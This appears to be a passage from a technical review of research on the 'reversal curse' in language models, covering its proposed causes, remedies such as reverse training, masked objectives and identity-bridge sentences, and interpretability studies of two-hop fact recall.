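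Learning "A is B" does slightly raise the score for "B is A" if the model also uses these vectors to score next tokens, with $u_x^{\top}\Theta u_y$ as the score of $y$ after $x$. In a large vocabulary of mostly unrelated vectors, a training step then raises the forward score by about $\eta$ and the reverse score by about $\eta\,(u_a \cdot u_b)^2$. If the overlap $u_a \cdot u_b$ is 0.1, the reverse score gains 1% as much as the forward score. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so the reverse score would gain only about 1/4,096 as much.

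Training also changes the vectors themselves, but *The Reversal Curse* sketches why this doesn't help either. An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. Adding that would help with later questions about B, but the update is "myopic" and depends only on how well the model predicted B from A. The key-value memories in a transformer's MLPs are also one-way, and the model could not recall in reverse the facts that Meng and colleagues wrote into them.

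### From one step to a whole training run

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that the asymmetry persists throughout training in two simple models. One is the model with scores $u_x^{\top}\Theta u_y$, which they call bilinear. Its training data consist of two-token sequences. All facts but one appear in both orders, and the test is the missing reverse of the remaining one. If $L(t)$ is the training loss at time $t$ and $L^{\text{rev}}(t)$ the loss on the missing sequence, then with high probability

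$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at all times. The exponent $\epsilon$ can be as close to zero as one likes, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, a training loss that has fallen to a thousandth of its initial value still leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of where it started. The proof requires fixed, random token vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other when there are many dimensions.

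Their other model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. During training, the probability of the right final token approaches 1 for every trained sentence. For a reversed sentence that was not in the training data, it never rises above chance, which is $1/M$ for a vocabulary of $M$ tokens.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and gradient descent acts directly on a combined matrix that a real transformer builds from several others. The last token, which is the arrow, also cannot attend to itself, so the model's prediction depends only on the entity before it. Such a model cannot represent the rule that ← undoes →, however many pairs it sees in both orders. The proof therefore shows that learning one direction does not by itself teach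 the other, but it doesn't show whether a model able to represent the rule would learn it.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but averaged over ten runs, it did no better than a uniform guess on the missing reversals. When the input was a single entity, the model's score for its partner was high in every direction that the training data contained and close to zero in the directions it lacked. A deep network can represent an inversion rule, so the model's failure here was in learning it. However, 140 examples may be too few to learn the rule from.

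*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives the same asymmetry by working out which solution training favors, instead of following the course of training. When the data contains only forward facts, the block of the weight matrix that should hold the reverse facts is zero in that solution.

Deep models may face a further obstacle. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer uses its lower layers to represent the words it has read and its upper layers to work out the details of the words it is about to produce. A sentence that ends in "Zorald Pfaff" would mainly train upper layers to produce the name, and a sentence that begins with it would train lower layers to recognize it. Because layers don't share weights, updating one set would not change the other. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding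 Problem?* gives a related account, which attributes the failure to inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept.

### The training objective

The update contains $e_a^{\top}$ because the loss trains the model to predict $b$ given $a$, never $a$ given $b$. If this causes the reversal curse, changing the objective should remove it, even with the same model and data.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, ran this test with GLM, a model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a blank using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on statements about the invented celebrities that put the name first. After next-token training, both the 2-billion and the 10-billion-parameter versions scored 0% on reversed questions. After blank-filling, they scored 88% and 74%, respectively. Blank-filling also changes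 which tokens attention can reach, so the two training methods differ in more than the loss. Still, the result shows that the 0% does not follow from the data alone or from anything fixed in the transformer design.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the argument in more general terms. By the chain rule of probability, there are two ways to write the probability of a pair of tokens:

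$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_1) = p(x_1 \mid x_2)\,p(x_2)$$

For a true probability distribution, $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$. A language model trained from left to right learns only the factors in the first product, and training does not force its estimate of $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ to agree with them. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such factorizations, and next-token training covers one.

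This explanation predicts that a model needs training on many factorizations, and that using context from both sides is not enough by itself. In a task with invented pairs of two-token items, Kitouni and colleagues found that next-token training gave 100% accuracy forward and 0% backward. Adding copies of the text with every token reversed did not help, because a backward question still requires the tokens within each item to be in their normal order. Standard masking, which hides a fixed share of tokens and uses the context on both sides, removed the asymmetry but got only about a fifth of the answers right in either direction. Hiding a varying share of the tokens, which trains the model on many factorizations, solved the task in both directions.

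After fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages, Mistral 7B answered 21% of forward questions correctly but only about 5% of backward ones. Its backward accuracy was roughly the same before fine-tuning.

The training objective is compatible with the weight asymmetry as an explanation, since it determines which weights get updated. But it doesn't explain everything. When Lv and colleagues used blank-filling to train models on sentences with the description first, the models still could not give the description for a name. The researchers suspect that a name calls up too many possible descriptions. *DiffER* (2026), a paper on the reversal curse in diffusion language models, points out that existing explanations rest almost entirely on left-to-right models, so it is still unclear whether the curse is purely a product of left-to-right training.

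### Recall that starts from names

Reversed multiple-choice questions are much easier than open ones, which Calderon and colleagues took as a sign that models store facts in both directions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found a strange exception. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and with four options. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B, in percent:

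| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The last row is puzzling because the model usually gives the right name when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but does little better than the 25% expected from guessing when that name is one of four options.

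Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias in recall, where the model starts from the names when a question contains them. To test this, they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact had a name as its subject in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and question type. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, given the description of the composer and four names, wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. It had learned that the composer was Uriah Hawthorne, but only from sentences that put the description first, so starting from a name did not help it recall this. Lin and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affects the answer by multiplying attention weights by gradients. In the middle and upper layers of two models, names affected the answer far more than descriptions did.

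Of the explanations here, only this one predicts that adding the right answer to a question can make the model worse at answering it. The cause of the bias is unknown. Training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of three did not help, and practice questions about other celebrities helped only with those celebrities.

Still, the bias depends on direction-specific storage, because starting from the name would have worked if the model had stored the description-first facts in both directions. For the name-first facts, the model succeeds at multiple choice by going from name to description. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can understand that A and B are equivalent, but a one-way lookup that usually starts from names is enough to explain their results. At least for facts learned in fine-tuning, this counts against the view that both directions are stored and only recall fails.

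### Too few reversed statements

Another explanation is how often facts appear in the training text. A few appear very often and most appear rarely, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this is why the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. For example, many articles mention Tom Cruise and then his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but very few start with her.

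If this is right, reverse accuracy should depend on how often the training text states that particular fact in reverse. Controlled experiments support this. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Seeing other facts in both orders made no difference to reverse accuracy in *The Reversal Curse* or in the 24-layer model, so a model fails because it hasn't seen the specific fact reversed, not because it lacks examples of reversal in general.

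A model can learn the reverse link from repetition within a text, without a separate sentence that states it. If a text mentions Cruise, then his mother, then Cruise again, his name also follows hers, so next-token training can teach the link from her to him. *RECALL* (2025) describes this effect and finds that such cycles arise naturally in pretraining text.

The scarcity of facts written in reverse order explains why GPT-4 scores 33% on reversed questions and not zero, and why the gap is only nine points for GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts. The weight mathematics alone does not explain these results. But the scarcity explanation presupposes the asymmetry, because if learning a fact in one order taught the other, it wouldn't matter how rarely people write it in reverse.

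### A failure of logic or a normal property of memory?

Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a basic failure of logical deduction in training. They also argue that models are poor meta-learners. Texts often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this pattern would make "B is A" more probable after training on "A is B".

*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* argues instead that the curse is a failure of lookup, not reasoning. Models reason in the context, where they do invert relations. For example, GPT-3.5 can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt first gives the name of Tom Cruise's mother. Without that context, a rare name like hers calls up few facts, because learning them would have done little to improve the model's predictions. On this view, the curse resembles being able to picture someone when you hear their name but not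 recall the name when you see their face.

The evidence supports the essay's claim about reasoning. Models reverse facts almost perfectly when the facts are in the prompt, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also concludes that the failure isn't caused by misunderstanding inverse relations. But rarity can't explain the failure in the fine-tuning experiments, because each description appeared as often as its name.

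The comparison with human memory is less convincing, because people show little asymmetry for single pairs, even though they find it hard to recite the alphabet or a poem backward. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) reports that people who have studied a pair of words recall the first from the second about as well as the second from the first, and that a forward advantage appears only for triples and longer lists. An invented celebrity and a description are much more like a pair than a list, yet GPT-3's accuracy fell from 96.7% to almost zero when the order was reversed.

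Many of the human experiments accidentally trained the backward direction or showed both items at once. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) avoided both problems, the second with a one-second delay between the items, and still found robust symmetry. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) reports that researchers have disputed since the 1960s how equal the two directions are, but describes the evidence that people form the backward link as robust overall. Other primates often fail to reverse what they have learned.

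Human memory may still store the two directions separately. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that, for words with related meanings, experimenters can change the forward and backward associations independently. If so, people differ from transformers less in how they store a pair than in how they learn it, since one exposure is enough for people to form both links. Perhaps people rehearse a pair in both orders while they study it. Next-token training has no such step, and the model gets one update for each prediction, in the order the text is written.

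## Can training remove the reversal curse, and what changes inside?

If a model cannot reverse "A is B" because next-token training never updates its prediction of A from B, then adding that update should remove the reversal curse. Researchers have added it by reordering the training text and by changing what the model has to predict, and both methods largely work, which supports the explanation. A newer method adds only sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is related to whom, so the method's partial success is harder to explain.

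Even when a remedy works, the model may hold two separate facts, one for each direction, rather than a single fact it can use in both.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues train the model on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" also appears as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise", so the model also trains on predicting Cruise after his mother's name. The training objective is still next-token prediction.

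The reversed text has to keep names intact. In a test with invented code names, the model was trained on every pair in forward order and on half of them in reverse order too, then tested on reversing the rest. Standard training scored 0%. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names, while keeping the names intact scored 100% for both. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also scored 100%, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

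Golovneva and colleagues also used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name, and asked for the name given the details. These are the results, in percent:

| Training | Full name from all details | Last name from all details | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Reversed word by word | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Reversed with names intact | 99.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

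The model in the last row can give almost everyone's full name but almost nobody's last name alone. The last name always followed the first name in its training text, so the model was never trained to predict the last name directly from the biography. The birth date alone was useless as a prompt because the name came after all six details in the reversed text. Reverse training evidently teaches the model the specific predictions that the reversed text contains, rather than a fact it can recall from any prompt.

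With invented celebrities, reversing random segments raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 0% to 99% at naming a person from a description, and from 4% to 70% at describing a person from a name. Keeping only names intact gave just 6% accuracy at describing people, because this method still scrambles the descriptions. The rise to 70% suggests that much of the difficulty in recalling descriptions comes from how the training text presents them. Lv and colleagues had suspected that the difficulty arises because a name calls up too many descriptions.

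The gains in pretraining were smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on two trillion tokens each. The reverse-trained model used half as much text as the standard model, but was trained on it in both directions. Given a celebrity's parent, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of the questions, compared with 3.9% for the standard model. Only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact, because finding names in so much text takes a lot of computation. This may have limited the gain.

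Training on reversed text can also teach a model to swap names where it shouldn't. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with statements like "Alice likes Bob", which doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. When the reversed sentences looked like ordinary ones, the model drew the invalid conclusion 44% of the time. Marking the reversed sentences with special tokens reduced this to 0%.

### Filling in hidden words

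Masked training, in which the model restores hidden words from the rest of the text, solved Kitouni and colleagues' simple reversal task when the share of hidden words varied. On a smaller set of invented biographies, their masked model identified 68% of people from the birth date alone, while a model trained to predict the next token scored 0%. A random mask sometimes hides the name and most other details but leaves the birth date, so the model gets some practice at predicting the name from the birth date. Such masks are rare, which may be why backward accuracy was still improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

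Masked diffusion language models learn in a similar way. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on parent-child facts stated in one order. On reversed questions, the diffusion models LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B scored between 44% and 54%, while three models that generate text from left to right scored between 0.5% and 16%.

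Jeon and colleagues point out that the training objective alone does not explain this. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "… is B", which trains the model to predict A when B is on the right, but the reversed question, "B is …", puts B on the left. Some mechanism must transfer what the model learned from one arrangement to the other.

They find it in the weights of a one-layer model. If B is visible at position $j$, it adds

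$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A at the hidden position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on the two positions, but the stored number $Y_{A,B}$ does not, because most current models use position only to decide where attention looks, not what it copies. Training on "… is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the higher value wherever B appears, as long as the hidden position attends to it.

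The effect on the reverse question follows from the gradients. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ and $p_{\text{rev}}$ be the model's predictions in the two arrangements, and let $Y_{:,B}$ be the column of $Y$ that holds everything B is evidence for. Then

$$\langle \nabla_{Y_{:,B}} L_{\text{fwd}},\ \nabla_{Y_{:,B}} L_{\text{rev}} \rangle = \alpha_B^{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_B^{\text{rev}}\,\langle p_{\text{fwd}} - e_A,\ p_{\text{rev}} - e_A \rangle > 0$$

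Both error vectors are negative at A and positive everywhere else, so their dot product is positive. A small training step on this column that lowers one loss therefore lowers the other. Next-token training on "A is B" does not update this column.

To test this account, Jeon and colleagues kept the data and objective the same and changed only how the model encodes position. With learned position vectors, which get mixed into what attention copies, a one-layer model scored 11.5% on reversed sequences of ten tokens. It scored 43.1% with rotary encoding, now the most common kind, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention for distance. All three versions scored at least 98% in the trained order. So the objective provides the missing update, but the architecture affects how much of it carries over to a new word order.

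In both arrangements in this analysis, the model predicts A from B. Predicting B from A depends on a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which training raises when it hides B. The shared weights make each prediction less dependent on word order, but each direction still depends on its own number.

Diffusion models still do worse on reversed questions than on the ones they trained on, but much of this gap could come from unfamiliar wording rather than the change of direction. In *DiffER*, LLaDA was trained on statements like "A's parent is B" and on one form of question about them, and it scored 92% on that form. On questions that ask for the child instead, it scored 46.7% ("Who is B's child?") and 24.9% ("Whose parent is B?"). But it also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent, as the training question did.

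### The prediction that matters

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of masked training does the work. They used four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 abstract entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse.
- Nonsense Entities has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity has the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*.
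- Semantic Structure has a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names.

The training data included many facts in both orders, to show that the relations can be reversed, but it included the test facts only in forward order.

They compared next-token training with two masked methods. In ordinary masked language modeling, the model sees the words on both sides of a gap. In masked fine-tuning, which Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) developed for left-to-right models in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, the model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, then learns to predict the complete sentence token by token. The test questions come without a masked copy.

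Next-token training scored close to 0% on all four benchmarks, and both masked methods did much better. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the masked training without ever hiding A, the entity that the reversed question asks for. They did this for the three benchmarks on which the change was well defined. These are the accuracies on reversed questions, in percent:

| Benchmark | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | A never hidden |
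|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The first two columns do not show which method is better, because on the last two benchmarks one method used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other used Gemma 3 4B. The last column is more important because it shows that seeing the context on both sides isn't enough to remove the reversal curse if the model never has to produce A.

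Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that A must be a prediction target. For masked fine-tuning, a more precise condition is that the model must have to produce A from B when A isn't visible. If the masked copy leaves A visible, the model still has to predict A in the complete sentence that follows, but it can copy A from a few words earlier instead of recalling it.

In another experiment, they produced the failure in the forward direction. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A is B" but hid only A and the relation, never B. When they then asked for B given A, the same order as in training, the model scored 0%. B had been visible in every example, but the model had never been trained to predict it. The direction of the failure therefore depends on which entity the model is trained to predict, not on word order.

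Practice at predicting A is not always enough. On Simple Reversal, hiding A was almost enough for masked fine-tuning, but masked language modeling succeeded reliably only if training hid both A and B at times.

The successful models had also learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

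### One fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded MLP activity at the position where the model gives its answer, to find out how the successful models store the two directions. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors for a fact and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. The vectors were far apart under both masked methods. In the masked language model, the reverse fact was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was.

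The two vectors should be some distance apart, because the questions have different words and answers. But if the model used one stored fact for both, the vectors should at least be closer to each other than those of unrelated facts are. In the key-value description of MLPs, distant vectors also mean the two questions activate different keys.

Two distant vectors could still be related in a consistent way. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "queen". To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reverse fact from the vector for its forward version, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the results from differences between separate facts. With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish them from differences between unrelated facts. With masked language modeling, it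 mostly confused them with differences between facts about the same entity.

They read this as evidence for two separate entries but acknowledge that a nonlinear link is possible. The probe could also miss some linear links. It looks for a typical direction in the differences, but if reversing a fact rotated its vector, the direction of the difference would vary from fact to fact, and the probe could fail even though the same matrix linked every pair.

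*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim et al., 2026) reports a similar link. When models were trained from scratch on synthetic networks of related entities, a bilinear structure emerged, in which a relation acts roughly like a matrix between two entity vectors. A single matrix can in principle serve both directions. Models with this structure could infer reverse facts they had not seen, and an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. Models without it showed the reversal curse, and edits did not carry over. So a transformer can store a fact in a form that links both directions, but there is no evidence that masked training produces this form in pretrained language models.

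### Adding sentences with no new information

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues add training sentences that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and call these an identity bridge. They keep the next-token objective and add no reversed facts. Researchers first proposed such sentences for two-hop queries.

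Their theory covers a one-layer transformer that learns $N$ couples, with wives $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and husbands $b_1, \dots, b_N$. Its input is a name and a relation, and it gives both equal attention. A single matrix $W$, the product of two trained matrices, turns the input into scores for all names. Leaving the relation aside for now, $W$ has four blocks. By symmetry, one number per block is enough to describe how much more the block favors the right name over the other names in it:

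$$M = \begin{pmatrix} f & g \\ l & m \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column applies when the input is a wife, and the right column applies when it is a husband. The top row scores wives and the bottom row scores husbands. So $l$ holds the forward facts (Alice to Bob), $g$ holds the reverse facts (Bob to Alice), and $f$ and $m$ map each name to itself.

Many matrices fit the training data equally well. Building on an earlier result, Ma and colleagues assume conditions under which gradient descent favors the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a matrix consists of few independent patterns. For $M$, it is

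$$\|M\|_* = \sqrt{f^2 + g^2 + l^2 + m^2 + 2\,|fm - gl|}$$

The first theorem covers training on forward facts alone, where the only constraint is that $l$ be at least 1. Setting $l = 1$ and everything else to zero gives a norm of 1. A nonzero $g$ would raise the norm to $1 + |g|$, so training leaves $g$ at zero, and the model gives all the wives the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

The second theorem adds the identity sentences, which require $f$ and $m$ to be at least 1 as well. If all three required numbers are 1, the two options for the reverse facts are

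$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ with norm } \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24 \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ with norm } 2$$

The matrix that includes the reverse facts now has the smaller norm because it needs only one pattern per couple, in which either name brings up both names. The matrix without the reverse facts needs two patterns per couple. The full problem has further terms, so the theorem guarantees only that $g$ is above zero, which is enough to rank Alice above the other wives. In an experiment with ten pairs, the trained weights matched both theorems.

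### What the proof assumes about relations

The model also has to choose between Alice and Bob himself, since it learned from the identity sentences to answer "Bob" when the input is Bob. This choice depends on the relation, and here the proof makes the strong assumption that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband" and that the vector for the identity relation is zero.

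Forward training teaches the model that "husband" favors the husbands over the wives. If "wife" is the negative of "husband", it automatically favors the wives. If "wife" had a separate vector, the training data would not involve it, and it would add nothing to the scores. The model would then treat "the wife of Bob" like "the name of Bob" and answer "Bob". The ranking among the wives does not depend on whether "wife" is the negative of "husband", because a relation adds the same amount to every wife's score.

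Ma and colleagues defend the assumption as an idealized version of what models learn about relations in pretraining, and cite the arithmetic of word embeddings. Though a pretrained model surely encodes something about how "husband" and "wife" are related, exactly opposite vectors are implausible. "Spouse", for instance, is its own inverse, so its vector would have to equal its own negative. Only the zero vector does, and with that vector the model could not distinguish Alice's spouse from Alice. The experiment with ten pairs doesn't test the assumption, because its relation vectors satisfy the assumption by design.

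### From one layer to a real model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. The plain identity sentences failed: the model never learned to reverse the facts. It learned to reverse some of them when Ma and colleagues replaced "The name of Alice is Alice" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and kept "The name of Bob is Bob". Repeating the forward facts helped a great deal. With six copies of each, accuracy on reversed questions rose to about 50%, compared with about 0% for forward facts alone. (The abstract in the conference program gives 40%.)

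A shortcut limits the method. The answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is" already appears in the question, so the model can learn to copy the name that follows "wife". Asked for Bob's wife, it then answers "Bob", which the theory would also predict without its assumption about opposite relations. The model picked up this shortcut within a few training steps, mostly lost it, and then slowly returned to it while learning the reverse facts. Accuracy also fell sharply with name length, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 10% for three-token names.

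These results seem to conflict with those of Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose models failed completely unless they were trained to predict A from B. The one-layer model is trained to predict A only when the input is A itself, yet it still learns the reverse facts. So not every model needs to be trained to predict A from B in order to learn them.

In Llama, the conflict is less clear. The model learns that the name of Alice's husband is Bob. If it therefore represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents Bob, then "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains it to predict Alice from something close to Bob, which is almost the same as the missing prediction. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model extends to Bob what it has learned about Alice's husband because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name. "The name of Alice is Alice" creates no such connection, which would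 explain why training on it failed. But they measured only the model's answers, so we don't know whether the two representations are close.

### The objective and the data

Changing either the training objective or the data can remove most of the curse, so neither is the sole cause. Next-token prediction trains only one direction of the fact in a sentence, while masking can train both. The objective is therefore the reason a single statement does not teach its reverse, at least in the models tested so far. The data mainly determines which facts a next-token model can still reverse. The identity bridge is a partial exception, because it adds data that never states the reverse fact directly.

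No remedy has yet been shown to make a pretrained language model store a fact once and use it in both directions. Reverse training and masking train the model to make the missing prediction, and limited evidence on masking suggests that the model then stores the fact as two separate entries. The best candidates for a single shared entry are the bilinear structure and the one-layer identity solution, in which both names of a couple can share one pattern. Both come from models trained from scratch on artificial data. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* also reports a new model design that overcomes the curse without reversed data or masking.

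## Are facts resolved too late in the layers to be used again?

A model can fail a two-hop query even if it has stored both facts in the right direction. The best-known explanation is that it works out the bridge entity too late in the forward pass.

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon. The lower layers must produce a vector for him from "performer" and "Imagine" before the layers above can look up his spouse. If this vector is ready after layer $b$, and $s$ is the highest layer at which the lookup of his spouse can still begin, the model can combine the two facts in one pass only if $b < s$.

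If facts are resolved too late to be used again, the bridge entity should appear in later layers in failed queries than in successful ones, and moving it to an earlier layer should fix the failures. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three recent large models combined up to three facts from the prompt at least 94% of the time, but combined two known facts from memory only 37 to 64% of the time. The models can evidently chain facts when they don't have to retrieve them from their weights.

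### Evidence for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They tested three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", in which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller". If the model resolves the first hop, the score should be higher with the original song more often than the 50% expected by chance. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B and 78% in the 70B. When they changed the relation instead of the song, the share also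 rose with model size, from 63% to 76%.

For the second hop, they adjusted the vector $x$ at the same position in the direction that most increases the score $R$ of the bridge entity:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x R(x)$$

They then calculated whether a tiny adjustment would bring the model's prediction closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Again at the best layer, it did so for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were therefore better at the first hop but not at the second.

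The second test is weak because it measures the direction of an effect but not its size, and doesn't measure whether the model's answer is right. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but about the same as the 45% expected from two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64%. The rate was much higher for some types of prompt. For prompts about the national anthem of the country led by a named president, it was 66 to 82%, depending on the model.

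The first-hop signal in the 7B model was strongest in the top layer, so no later layer could use it. This may only be an artifact of the logit lens, which decodes early layers poorly.

### Where Lennon and Ono appear

Biran and colleagues instead used Patchscopes, which can decode a whole name from a low layer. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from the public database Wikidata and tested six models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model also gave the right answer with the song missing ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation missing ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This left 70,000 to 74,000 queries per model.

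They sampled two groups from these. In the failures, the model gets both facts right separately but the two-hop query wrong. In the successes, it gets the two-hop query and the first fact right. They did not require it to get the second fact right separately, so some successes may not involve combining two known facts.

They took the vector at "Imagine" from each layer, inserted it into a second prompt at every layer, and sampled three descriptions each time. If any description named Lennon, they counted him as present at the layer the vector came from. They did the same at the last token, "is", for both Lennon and Ono.

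When the models answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 46 to 75% of cases. On average, the entity first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The final answer appeared at the last token in 71 to 86% of cases, on average between layers 13 and 17 in the smaller models and at layer 31 in Llama 3 70B.

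Biran and colleagues used attention knockout to study how the two hops connect. They blocked the last token, "is", from reading "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the model lost the right answer. They also looked for the bridge entity in the last token's vectors. At least one of these methods detected a transfer from "Imagine" to "is" in 78 to 97% of the questions the model answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers. This suggests that the model resolves the first hop at "Imagine", passes the result to "is", and resolves the second hop there.

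The last step also differs from ordinary recall. For questions about a single fact, Geva and colleagues found that attention usually makes the answer the top prediction. For two-hop queries, MLPs did this more often than attention in all six models, as one would expect if the upper MLPs perform a second lookup.

In failures, the transfer seemed to happen earlier than in successes in five of the six models. In Llama 3 8B it came at layer 7.5 on average, although the bridge entity did not appear until layer 11.9, so the last token may have drawn on the "Imagine" position before that position encoded Lennon. But the looser criterion for failures could alone explain the earlier detection. Any change in the output counted as a transfer in failures, whereas in successes the block had to make a right answer wrong.

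### Back-patching

To test whether late resolution causes the failures, Biran and colleagues moved vectors from higher layers to lower ones. They call this back-patching, and it has three steps:

1. Run the failed query and save the vector at one token, say "Imagine", after a higher layer such as 20.
2. Run the same query again, but replace the vector at that token after a lower layer, such as 8, with the saved one.
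3. Let the pass continue and read the answer.

If the saved vector encodes Lennon, the model can retry the lookup of his spouse in layers 9 to 20. The researchers counted a query as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Back-patching at the end of the first hop rescued 32 to 66% of failures, and back-patching at the last token rescued 36 to 62%. They conclude that the later layers sometimes lack what the second hop needs.

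These rates are upper bounds, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, back-patching would rescue 39% of failures. The true effect of luck is smaller, because neighboring pairs give similar results, but the study has no baseline, such as patching in unrelated vectors, for measuring it. Every query the model already answered correctly also stayed "correct" under this rule, but that only means at least one pair preserved each right answer.

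Choosing the layers in advance gives much smaller gains. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) moved vectors from layer 15 to layer 8 in Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the token positions. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, while a chain of thought reached 27.4%. The net gain was about 6% of the questions that the model had got wrong, whereas Biran and colleagues rescued 41 to 42% of failures in the same model. The two results are not directly comparable, because some of the questions in *Auto-Patching* involve facts that the model doesn't know.

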